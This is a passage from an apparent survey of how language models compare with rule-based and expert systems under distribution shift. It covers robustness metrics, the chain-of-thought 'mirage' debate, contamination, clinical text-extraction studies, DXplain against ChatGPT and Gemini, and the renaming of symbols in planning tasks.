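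Rigid scoring can also reflect how a model is used. If the bank passes a model's reply to a payment system that accepts only "hold" or "release", a reply like "I would stop this one" fails. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) measures accuracy separately from whether a program can read the output. Across 140,000 outputs from four models, sensitivity to format differed sharply by model. Developers can restrict a model to permitted outputs, which ensures that a program can read the reply, but the reply may still be wrong.

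The newest models that Hua and colleagues tested date from early 2025. More capable models may well do better, since *Prompt Design at Scale* describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 was sensitive to format, but less so than GPT-3.5.

### Source drop and target drop

When accuracy falls in a new domain, the model may have failed to transfer what it learned, or the new domain may just be harder. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) use two measures to separate these explanations.

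Suppose a model learns to tell positive from negative book reviews and scores 90 on new book reviews. On airline reviews it scores 78. A model of the same type that learned from airline reviews scores 80 on them. Then:

source drop = score at home − score after transfer = 90 − 78 = 12

target drop = score of a model trained on the new domain − score after transfer = 80 − 78 = 2

The source drop is the target drop (2 points) plus the difference between the two in-domain scores (10 points). So 10 of the 12 points lost come from the target domain being harder, and 2 come from training on a different kind of review.

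The source drop can also hide a problem. If a model scores 70 in its original domain and 78 in an easier one, its score rises by 8 points, but if a model trained on the easier domain would have scored 90 there, the target drop is 12 points. Calculating the target drop requires enough labelled data from the new domain to train a model, which a company entering a new market may not have. Seegmiller and Preum measured a kind of target drop, because they compared each model with one trained on the target users.

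Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts across 21 models and seven tasks. They compared models fine-tuned on one domain with language models that received only four worked examples in the prompt. These are some of the scores, where higher is better:

| Task | Best fine-tuned model, at home | Best fine-tuned model, new domain | GPT-4, at home | GPT-4, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
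| Sentiment of a review | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Sentiment about one aspect of a product | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Answering questions | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |

The fine-tuned models usually did best on data from their own domain. In new domains, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did best in three of the seven tasks (summarisation and the two kinds of sentiment analysis). A smaller drop does not necessarily mean a better score in the new domain. In the second row, the fine-tuned model lost 27 points and GPT-4 only 3, but their final scores were almost equal because GPT-4 had started so much lower.

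For GPT-4, "at home" meant only that the four examples came from the same domain as the test question. Its pretraining data may have covered all the domains, which included Amazon reviews, Wikipedia articles and Reddit posts, in which case it faced a much milder shift than the fine-tuned models did.

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion using the BOSS benchmark, which covers five tasks with 20 datasets and pairs training and test sets that are as dissimilar in meaning as possible. Fine-tuned models did better on data similar to their training set if they had enough training data, while language models with examples in the prompt did better on the shifted data. Five established methods for making fine-tuned models more robust brought no significant improvement. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because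 they tested models from 2023 or earlier.

BOSS and similar benchmarks use shifts chosen for their difficulty, which can make models seem less robust than they are. Among the language models that Calderon and colleagues tested, the difference in difficulty between domains accounted for 71% to 99% of the variation in source drops, depending on the task. A large source drop on a hard test set may therefore be weak evidence of poor robustness.

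### Effective robustness

More accurate models tend to be more accurate on shifted data too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that standard accuracy predicted accuracy under shift well. Researchers therefore use effective robustness to find out whether a model does better than its ordinary accuracy would predict:

effective robustness = A_Q − β(A_P)

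A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy predicted from its in-distribution score by a curve fitted to ordinary baseline models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on the newer photographs, so the curve would predict roughly 64% for a model that scores 76% on ImageNet. CLIP scored about 6 points above that prediction, which gives it an effective robustness of about 6, although it still lost accuracy.

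The same paper notes that training on more data of the same kind raises accuracy but not effective robustness. Adding a million similar photographs improves a model's accuracy on shifted data only as much as its improvement on familiar data predicts, while adding different kinds of images can improve it further. This fits the idea that pretraining helps because its data is broad, and not merely because there is a lot of it.

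However, the measure can mislead if models learned from different data. CLIP never trained on ImageNet specifically, and its training data may have included images like those in the "shifted" test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) therefore predicted accuracy on the shifted test from several test sets, which together covered the training data of all the models. CLIP-like models had a much smaller advantage by this measure.

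*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies the same method to text, comparing more than 350 models with a curve fitted to fully fine-tuned ones. Outsiders can't properly make Shi and colleagues' correction for today's commercial models because they don't know what was in the training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues also point out that the relationship between the two accuracies doesn't hold for every type of shift. Where it doesn't hold, there is no reliable baseline.

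### Is step-by-step reasoning a mirage?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In principle, this helps with unfamiliar problems because a model can combine familiar steps in a new order. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the steps mostly reproduce patterns from the training data and fail on problems that don't fit those patterns.

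Researchers trained small language models from scratch on an artificial task so they could control what the models had seen. The task uses two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In each problem, the model must apply a sequence of these operations, and the training examples include the intermediate string.

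The models solved every problem that used a sequence of steps from their training data. In one test, the training data contained three of the four possible two-step sequences, and the missing one was to move the first letter to the end twice. The models solved only 0.01% of the problems that used the missing sequence. They typically got the intermediate string right and then finished as if the problem used one of the sequences they had trained on. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed completely on strings of three or five letters.

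Zhao, Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned two pretrained open models on the task. Both scored 100% on familiar sequences. On new sequences of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B's solutions were exactly correct in 8.52% of cases and Qwen3-14B's in 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both also scored 0% on one-step problems, which are easier. They had apparently learned a fixed two-step pattern rather than the operations themselves.

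Some of the other failures say little about language models. In the most extreme tests, one operation never appeared in training, so no learner could have known what its symbol meant. The paper's theorem is also weaker than it looks. It limits the average error on new problems to

training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data,

where B is the largest possible error and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. If the new sequences never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. Even a program that performed every operation perfectly would satisfy it. The theorem therefore allows models to fail but doesn't predict that they will.

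In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post replying to the paper, Goedecke objected that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. This objection is somewhat weaker now that the published experiments include models of up to 14 billion parameters. Goedecke also argued that the task is computation and not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. That is a good objection to broad claims about reasoning, but the task is still fair for comparing language models with rule engines, because it requires applying fixed operations in a new order, which rule engines do reliably. Finally, Goedecke argued that people also reason badly outside their field, and the paper didn't compare the models with people.

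Later experiments provide stronger evidence against the mirage argument. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, on a similar task with five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. They then tested it on longer sequences:

| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
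|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps only | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps, written out | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps, written out | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three steps, final answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

A model trained only on single steps could combine three of them correctly more than 90% of the time. Liang and colleagues also prove that the error on a whole sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the sum of the errors on its steps, regardless of the number of steps. A model that performs each familiar step reliably can therefore solve an unfamiliar sequence of them.

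However, the steps became less reliable in longer sequences. An accuracy of 99.3% on three-step problems corresponds to about 99.8% per step, if errors are independent. At that rate the model would solve 98% of nine-step problems, but it solved 79%. In tests where one operation had appeared only in single-step training examples, average accuracy on seven-step problems also fell from 85% to 68% when the written steps left out the current string and the remaining operations. A rule engine stores this information separately, so it doesn't have this problem.

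Experiments with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, help explain the conflicting results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. The paper notes an earlier study, however, in which separate skills were enough. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

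Suitable training data can improve the results further. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a model that was trained on problems of at most four steps and solved every test problem, including those with up to 11. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models generalized to more numbers than in training and to solutions of unfamiliar shapes, but some shapes remained difficult.

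The near-zero scores in the mirage study therefore seem to reflect narrow training more than a general limit of language models. The smaller models generalised when trained on varied multi-step problems, and frontier models train on a huge variety of them, so there is little reason to expect frontier models to score so low. The evidence does support the more modest claim that reliability depends on which combinations a model has trained on and can fall as problems get longer. Researchers have examined this dependence in more realistic tasks by renaming symbols.

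### Leaked test questions

A model can also seem robust because its training data included the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Benchmark questions are often on the internet, where developers collect much of their training data. If the answers are collected too, the model may recall them instead of working them out.

Suppose a model scores 78% on the source domain and would score 60% on unseen questions from a new domain. If 40% of the new domain's test questions leaked into its training data, and it answers 95% of those correctly, its measured score is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%. The drop from the source domain then appears to be 4 points when it is really 18. The leak also inflates effective robustness, because it raises accuracy on the new domain without raising the accuracy predicted from the source domain.

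If the home-domain test leaked into the training data, contamination can instead make a model seem to fail to transfer when it has not. For example, a model that would score 60% on fresh questions in both domains might score 74% on the leaked home test, and then seem to lose 14 points in the new domain.

The first effect doesn't require exact copies of the pretraining data, since close resemblance can be enough. In the monograph on deep learning, Zhao adds that such a model can still fail when a task's goals or hidden assumptions change, and that developers can tailor a model even to the scoring method.

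One solution is to write new questions after the training cut-off. If these concern recent events, the prompt should supply the relevant facts, because otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that the model lacks them. Another solution is to invent the material, as the mirage study did with letter strings and *Prompt Design at Scale* did with a synthetic corpus, although such tasks are less like the ones people use models for.

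## Head-to-head tests in medicine

Hospital records are useful for comparing language models with rule-based systems because they are private, and so unlikely to be in a language model's training data. They also contain natural distribution shifts, because two physicians may describe the same injury in different words. Researchers have used them to compare how well the two kinds of system find mistakes in reports, extract symptoms from physicians' notes and suggest diagnoses.

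### Left-right errors in X-ray reports

A radiologist who writes "right" instead of "left" can cause a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of the body. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding such errors at three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. Each program received a radiologist's report and the physician's orders, which state the body part and the side. The programs did not receive the X-rays. They had to flag any report that contradicted the orders or itself.

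Checking whether "left" and "right" match is not enough, because 70% of the reports covered several orders at once. If a physician orders X-rays of the chest and the left shoulder, a fracture of the right collarbone makes sense among the chest findings, because a chest X-ray shows both collarbones. Under the heading "left shoulder", it must be a mistake. Radiologists also made errors more often in these combined reports (1.47%) than in reports on a single order (0.57%).

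The rules were a dictionary of what an X-ray of each body part can show. The entry for "knee", for example, included the femur and the tibia. A parser read the report term by term, kept track of the body part and side being discussed, and checked them against the dictionary and the orders. A radiologist refined the dictionary by reviewing the program's mistakes on 7,307 reports from two of the branches.

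Weng and colleagues then tried to improve these basic rules in two ways. In one version, the radiologist added workarounds for colleagues' writing habits, such as putting the side after the finding ("genuvarum, Rt."). In the other, OpenAI's GPT-4o first extracted the body parts and sides from the report in standard terms, and the rules then checked what it had extracted. They also had GPT-4o do the task alone, with a prompt containing instructions and four worked examples.

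The team tested all these systems on 1,804 reports from the third branch, which it had not used during development. Only 18 contained a left-right error. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| System | Errors found (of 18) | False alarms (of 1,786) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | 10 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.556 |
| Rules with workarounds | 14 | 2 | 0.875 | 0.778 |
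| GPT-4o alone | 16 | 57 | 0.219 | 0.889 |
| Rules fed by GPT-4o | 16 | 7 | 0.696 | 0.889 |

The basic rules missed eight of the 18 errors but raised almost no false alarms. GPT-4o alone missed two errors, but nearly four out of five reports it flagged had no error. It found two more errors than the rules with workarounds but raised 55 more false alarms. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms, because a radiologist can dismiss one by rereading the report, while a missed error could contribute to the removal of a healthy kidney. But staff may start to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

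The rules had high precision partly because they default to "no error" when wording is unfamiliar. If the parser doesn't recognise a phrase, it has nothing to compare with the orders, so it lets the report through. Unfamiliar wording therefore mostly reduced the rules' recall. At this branch, the default answer was right 99% of the time.

GPT-4o interprets every report, so unusual but valid wording can cause a false alarm. In 28 of its 59 mistakes, it treated an acceptable way of writing, such as describing both sides together, as an error. In 11 others, it flagged a different kind of problem, such as a report that skipped part of an order. In another nine, its reasoning was inconsistent, such as when it concluded that there was no left-right error but flagged the report anyway.

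When GPT-4o only extracted the terms, the rules found 16 errors and raised seven false alarms. Five of the false alarms came from a flaw already in the rules. The parser treated it as an error when radiologists mentioned the opposite side for comparison. The version with workarounds had avoided these false alarms only because its dictionary happened to lack the plural forms of the words in those reports. GPT-4o changed the plurals to singulars, so the parser recognised the words and flagged the reports.

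The team did not fix every known problem of this kind. When it tried to add rules for unusual cases, the new rules interacted with old ones in unintended ways and made the system less reliable.

### Why GPT-4o's precision fell

GPT-4o's precision of 0.219 looks like a collapse from the 0.979 it had scored on another test set. Weng and colleagues built that other set from 889 correct reports from the first two branches, plus a copy of each in which a radiologist had changed one "left" to "right" or the reverse, so half of the reports contained an error.

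GPT-4o's results on this synthetic set and on the two sets of real reports were:

| Reports | Share with an error | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic set | 50% | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.979 |
| Real reports, first two branches | 1.4% | 89.2% | 1.7% | 0.423 |
| Real reports, new branch | 1.0% | 88.9% | 3.2% | 0.219 |

The false-positive rate rose by only about one percentage point, from 2.0% on the synthetic set (18 of 889) to 3.2% at the new branch (57 of 1,786). But errors were 50 times rarer at the new branch. The formula for precision given earlier, πr / (πr + (1 − π)f), shows how much this matters. With the recall and false-positive rate from the synthetic set and the new branch's share of errors, GPT-4o's precision would have been

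(0.00998 × 0.953) / (0.00998 × 0.953 + 0.99002 × 0.0202) ≈ 0.32.

Label shift alone would therefore have lowered precision from 0.98 to 0.32. Changes in GPT-4o's error rates account for the rest of the fall, to 0.22.

The ratio of false alarms to errors found separates the two effects more clearly. It rose by a factor of about 168, from 18:847 on the synthetic set to 57:16 at the new branch. The number of correct reports for every report with an error rose from one to 99, which accounts for a factor of 99 and leaves a factor of only 1.7 for changes in GPT-4o's performance.

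Weng and colleagues also conclude that the rarity of errors is the main explanation, though they can't rule out other differences between the branches. Results on the real reports from the first two branches support this conclusion. On those reports, GPT-4o's false-positive rate was slightly lower than on the synthetic set, but its precision was still only 0.423.

However, label shift explains much less of the difference between the two sets of real reports. Errors were only slightly rarer at the new branch, which alone would have lowered precision from 0.42 to 0.34. Precision actually fell to 0.22, and most of the remaining drop came from a rise in the false-positive rate from 1.7% to 3.2%. The comparison included thousands of correct reports, so that rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

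One possible reason is that reports at the new branch covered more orders (2.5 on average, compared with 2.0), and GPT-4o's alarms were more likely to be false on such reports. The team had also used reports from the first two branches to write the prompt. GPT-4o was therefore sensitive to the change of branch, but comparing 0.979 with 0.219 greatly exaggerates the effect.

The basic rules' false-positive rate hardly changed, going from about 0.12% at the first two branches to 0.11% at the new one. At the new branch, GPT-4o would have needed a false-positive rate of about 0.13%, roughly 25 times lower than its actual rate, to match the precision of the rules with workarounds. A newer model might come much closer, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and some of its mistakes were simple contradictions.

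ClinicalBERT, a much smaller neural network pretrained on medical text, did worse at the new branch than label shift alone would explain. Weng and colleagues fine-tuned it on their reports, including many with artificially swapped sides. Its false-positive rate rose from 1.2% on the synthetic set to nearly 14% at the new branch. Label shift alone would have reduced its precision to about 0.38, but the actual figure was 0.047.

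ClinicalBERT seems to have relied on surface cues. The team examined 44 of the model's most confident mistakes and found that fewer than half of the most influential words were relevant to left-right errors. In one false alarm, the model gave weight to "otherwise" and "obvious" and overlooked "Lt".

The synthetic errors were also easier to find than real ones. The basic rules caught 88% of the synthetic errors but only 68% of the real errors from the first two branches, even though the radiologist had tuned the rules on those reports. A random swap often produces an obvious contradiction, while real errors can be subtler, for example when a radiologist copies an old paragraph and forgets to change the side.

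### How much 18 errors can show

The new branch had only 18 errors, so each one changes recall by more than five percentage points. Approximate 95% confidence intervals for recall are 31–78% for the basic rules, 52–94% for the rules with workarounds and 65–99% for GPT-4o, with or without the rules. These intervals overlap a great deal, and GPT-4o was ahead of the rules with workarounds by only two reports, so the test can't establish that it finds more errors than carefully tuned rules.

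For the same reason, it is unclear whether the rules became worse at finding errors when they were moved to the new branch. Recall fell from 68% to 56% for the basic rules and from 91% to 78% for the version with workarounds, but falls of this size could easily be due to chance. The earlier scores were also inflated, because they came from the reports the radiologist had used to correct the rules. Some of the apparent loss may therefore reflect overfitting to those reports rather than an effect of the new branch.

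Weng and colleagues report that recall differed significantly between the three versions of the rules (p = 0.0498). They ranked the versions by recall on each of the three sets of reports and tested whether the rankings agreed. On every set, the rules fed by GPT-4o had the highest recall, followed by the rules with workarounds and then the basic rules. This is some evidence that both changes helped, but the test does not account for the size of the differences, and two of the three sets came from the branches where the team had developed the rules.

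The difference in precision is much more certain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 13–33% for GPT-4o alone and 62–98% for the rules with workarounds, and the false alarms come from 1,786 reports rather than 18.

One radiologist both wrote the rules and labelled the reports, which could have favoured the rules. A second radiologist independently checked 500 reports, including 100 of the 120 with errors, and disagreed about only one. This makes a large bias unlikely, although both radiologists might treat borderline cases the same way. The first radiologist had counted ambiguous reports as correct, so flagging one counted as a false alarm even if there was good reason to flag it.

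### New physicians and new hospitals

Kaster, Hillis and colleagues (2025) at Washington University in St. Louis tested more directly how much performance each approach loses when the writer changes. For *Comparison of rule- and large language model-based phenotype extraction from clinical notes*, they built one rule-based program and three based on language models to extract signs of neurofibromatosis type 1, a rare genetic disorder that affects several organ systems, from physicians' notes. They developed the programs on one physician's notes and then ran them on a second physician's notes, first with the programs unchanged and then after adapting them to the second physician's terminology.

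The study measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only if both are high. At the new branch in Taiwan, GPT-4o alone had a recall of 0.89 but an F1 score of 0.35, compared with an F1 score of 0.82 for the rules with workarounds.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First physician's notes, after refinement | Rules scored higher than the language models |
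| Second physician's notes, before refinement | F1 fell by 8.8% for the rules and by 4.4–5.1% for the language models |
| Second physician's notes, after refinement | Rules scored higher again |

The rules therefore lost nearly twice as much as the language models when the physician changed, but did best once somebody had adapted them. They may have been ahead before they were adapted, if their F1 score on the first physician's notes was more than about 5% above the language models'. The comparison also involves only two physicians, and another pair might differ much more or much less in how they write.

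Washington University in St. Louis' *Leveraging AI to improve NF1 patient care*, a short summary of the study, describes the refined rules as more precise and the language models as better at generalising without adjustments. Rules may therefore be the better option for a hospital that has an expert and labelled notes available each time a new physician or clinic joins, while a hospital that wants to use the same program across many clinics without adapting it may benefit more from language models, because their performance drops less.

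Rules can lose much more when they move to a different health system. *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* (Novoa-Laurentiev, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes rules written at Mass General Brigham in Boston to find symptoms of blood clots. The researchers tested the rules on small batches of notes and corrected the mistakes after each round. In the first round on patients with clots, only half of the symptoms the rules flagged were real. By the 26th round, the rules made no mistakes on the batch.

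The rules then went to two university health systems, in Kentucky and Pennsylvania, that used different record software:

| Health system | Precision of rules | Recall of rules | Recall of fine-tuned neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Kentucky | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Penn State Health | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Almost everything the rules flagged was still a real symptom, but they missed more than a third of the symptoms. They missed a bruise, for example, because one physician had written "black and blue area", a phrase that was not in their vocabulary. They also failed on "SOB not resolved" (SOB means shortness of breath), because they treated "resolved" as a sign that the symptom had gone and did not account for the "not".

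The neural network in the last column, a small medical model that the team had fine-tuned on the Boston notes, missed even more. Some of its misses involved unfamiliar terms, such as a part of the ankle that the Boston notes had not mentioned. Learning from examples does not by itself make a system more robust than rules if the examples come from one place. Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues expect large language models to generalise better across hospitals because they train on much more data, but they did not test one.

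### Comparisons without a change of hospital

Language models can also find more than rules do when the source of the text has not changed. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-ray reports that follow up on earlier scans. The first task was to identify sentences that compare the new scan with an old one, such as "the heart remains enlarged" but not "the heart is enlarged". On 1,975 sentences from 500 reports, they compared five open language models with labels that earlier researchers had produced using rules and an initial vocabulary of 8,752 phrases.

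| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 98.5% | 71.2% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.4% | 96.8% | 94.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.7% | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.1% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

The published scores imply that about 650 sentences contained a comparison. The rules missed nearly 190 of them and wrongly flagged about seven other sentences. Llama missed about 20 and wrongly flagged about 60.

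This study does not test a distribution shift, because its 500 reports are a random sample from the same collection of records that the earlier researchers had labelled with the rules. The rules' low recall therefore shows how widely the wording of comparisons varies even within one collection. For example, a list of phrases that includes "increased" and "unchanged" can still miss a sentence about a tube that has moved since the last scan.

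Llama's higher F1 score also depends on comparisons being common in these reports, where they made up about a third of the sentences. If comparisons were as rare as left-right errors and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be roughly 58% for the rules and 18% for Llama. The 58% may be too high, because Wang and colleagues used the rule-based labels to choose the sentences without comparisons.

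The gap was smaller on the second task, deciding whether the patient's condition had improved, worsened or stayed the same. The rules had an overall F1 score of 78.5%, compared with 78.9% for Llama and 83.8% for the best model, Qwen2.5 72B. Llama was therefore much better than the rules at noticing that a sentence described a change, but barely better at determining its direction. Some mistakes occurred because models did not always count a new illness as a worsening.

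Some other comparisons within a single institution found little difference. Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues (2026), in *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, used notes from Mount Sinai, a health system in New York, to identify complications of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. On individual notes, the rules identified two serious kinds of complication with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.84, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 for GPT-4. A small neural network helped the rules recognise negation, so they were not purely hand-written.

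Precision fell to 0.48 for the rules and 0.68 for GPT-4 when Schmidt and colleagues used them to classify whole patients. The patients had about 85 notes each on average, and the rules assigned each patient the most severe complication found in any note, so a single false alarm could be enough to misclassify someone. A program that is reliable on one note can become unreliable because of how a hospital uses it, even if the notes are no different.

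The rules took more than two months to write, while the prompt for GPT-4 took about a day. This matters for robustness because someone may have to repeat part of the work when conditions change. If rewriting a prompt takes hours and rewriting rules takes weeks, a hospital that notices the problem can adapt the language model sooner.

Small language models do not always match well-made rules. *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients* (Wiesmüller, Kreiner and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-written text patterns with Mistral 7B, a small model that the researchers could run on their own computers. Both extracted physical activities well from messages written by Austrian diabetes patients. But when they had to use the messages to correct the patients' records, for example by changing 40 minutes of exercise to 30, the rules had an F1 score of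 0.73 and Mistral only 0.37.

Privacy rules prevented the team from sending real messages to OpenAI, so it compared GPT-4.1 with the other systems on 100 synthetic ones. GPT-4.1 did better than Mistral but not consistently better than the hand-written patterns. Mistral had generated the synthetic messages in the style of real ones, so they may have been more uniform than patients' messages. The test messages also came from the same service as the development messages, so the results don't show how either approach would handle messages from a different service.

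Like GPT-4o, the newer GPT-5.2 tended to produce false positives. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* tested it on 100 notes from one centre, asking it to decide which of 17 kinds of symptom, such as weakness or pain, each note described. *Phenotypic Diversity in Multiple Sclerosis*, which used the same method, gives the model's recall as 0.92 and its precision as 0.73. GPT-5.2 agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but it produced more false positives than they did. Because these symptoms are much more common than left-right errors, false positives lowered GPT-5.2's precision far less than they lowered GPT-4o's.

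### DXplain against ChatGPT and Gemini

The studies above all concern reading text. Diagnosis is closer to what the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s did. One of them, DXplain, is still in use, and Massachusetts General Hospital has developed it since the 1980s. Its knowledge base covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings, and how they are related. A user enters a patient's findings, and DXplain ranks the diagnoses that could explain them. It relies more on weights than on if-then rules, but people built its knowledge base by hand.

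*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases. Three academic medical centres had written the cases more than 20 years earlier, based on real patients. The cases seem never to have been published, so the language models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The DXplain team had not used the cases to build its system either.

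Each system produced a list of 25 possible diagnoses. The table shows how often the correct one was on the list:

| | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| With laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

DXplain did best in every row, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With laboratory results, it led ChatGPT by three cases. The study came from the laboratory that develops DXplain. The results suggest that DXplain, a specialised system developed over four decades, performed about as well as the two general-purpose language models.

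ChatGPT and Gemini received the original case descriptions, but DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so people had to translate the cases for it. Six physicians marked the clinical findings, three to each case, and the study kept only findings that at least two of the three had marked. Two other researchers then matched these findings to DXplain's terms and converted laboratory values into categories such as "high" or "normal".

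The physicians therefore removed much of the variation in how the cases were written before DXplain received them, as physicians did for MYCIN by answering its questions. The results show that DXplain's knowledge still worked on new cases, but not that the program could handle unfamiliar wording. Feldman and colleagues report preliminary work in which a language model did the translation, so DXplain may not always need physicians for this step.

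The selection of cases also favoured DXplain in one respect, because its knowledge base contained all 36 correct diagnoses. The study therefore did not test diseases missing from the knowledge base, which DXplain could not have named but a language model might have, if its training data described them.

DXplain missed nine diagnoses even though they were within its scope. In several cases, a patient with a rare disease had only vague findings, such as fever and anaemia, and DXplain gave priority to common diseases that fitted equally well. Favouring common diseases is usually sensible, but it lowers accuracy on cases that physicians chose because they were hard. In another case, DXplain's profile of a blood disorder lacked a relevant laboratory finding. In another, a patient with a tear in the aorta had been in pain for three weeks, which the knowledge base weighted too heavily as evidence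 against the diagnosis. DXplain's developers can correct errors like the last two once they know about them.

The systems often failed on different cases. DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 7 of the 12 cases that ChatGPT missed and in 9 of the 14 that Gemini missed. Each language model listed it in 4 of the 9 cases that DXplain missed. A physician who consulted both kinds of system would therefore have seen the right diagnosis more often than with either alone, but would have had a longer list to consider.

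The language models' scores may also depend on details of the test. Feldman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rutledge, who gave the same 36 cases to ChatGPT-4 and found the correct diagnosis among its first six suggestions 61% of the time. In Feldman and colleagues' own test, the correct diagnosis was among the first five suggestions in only 36% of cases. One extra suggestion is unlikely to explain a gap of about nine cases. Differences in the prompt, the model version or the scoring could all have contributed, and any of them could change the score by more than DXplain's lead.

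Gemini stopped answering about halfway through the cases and responded that it was only a language model. It continued only after the researchers changed the opening of the prompt. A hospital that relied on an automatic connection to the model would have needed someone to notice and fix this.

These models date from early 2024, and newer ones are better at diagnosis. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a 2026 study of 21 language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Researchers gave the models 29 published cases in stages, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then adding examination and laboratory results. Given all the information, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. Combined scores across the stages of a case ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

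The models did much worse early on, when they had to list possible diagnoses from limited information. Each failed to produce an appropriate list more than 80% of the time. This is consistent with the better results in the DXplain study, which gave credit if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere among 25 suggestions and did not judge the rest of the list.

The cases were published, so the models may have seen them in training, which could have inflated their high scores for final diagnoses. The study also included no expert system. It is good evidence that language models have improved since 2024, but it can't show whether they now do better than DXplain on cases new to both.

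## Renamed symbols and changed rules in planning and reasoning

In planning tasks, researchers can replace every name without changing the logic, or keep the names and change what they mean. This can make it easier to tell why a system failed than in hospital records, where the wording, the patients and the share of errors often change together. Symbolic programs still work after the renaming, but a change of meaning makes them wrong until someone edits their rules. A language model may succeed or fail in either case.

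### What renaming does to a planning task

A planning task consists of an initial state (the facts that are true at the start), a set of actions, and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true for the action to be possible, and effects, the facts it adds or removes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. If a truck in Paris carries a package for London and a road connects the two cities, one plan is to drive to London and unload.

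The table shows the "drive" action in simplified notation, before and after someone replaces its names with random strings:

| | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Action | drive(truck, from, to) | qxv(a, b, c) |
| Preconditions | at(truck, from), connected(from, to) | zrk(a, b), mwp(b, c) |
| Adds | at(truck, to) | zrk(a, c) |
| Removes | at(truck, from) | zrk(a, b) |

A symbolic planner works much like the inference engine of an expert system. People write the actions, and the planner searches the states those actions can produce, checking only whether symbols match. If a precondition holds in the original state, its renamed version holds in the renamed state, and the action produces the renamed version of the same next state. Therefore, as long as different names stay different, every valid plan for the original task corresponds to a valid plan of the same length for the renamed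 task. At most, renaming might change the search order of a planner that breaks ties alphabetically.

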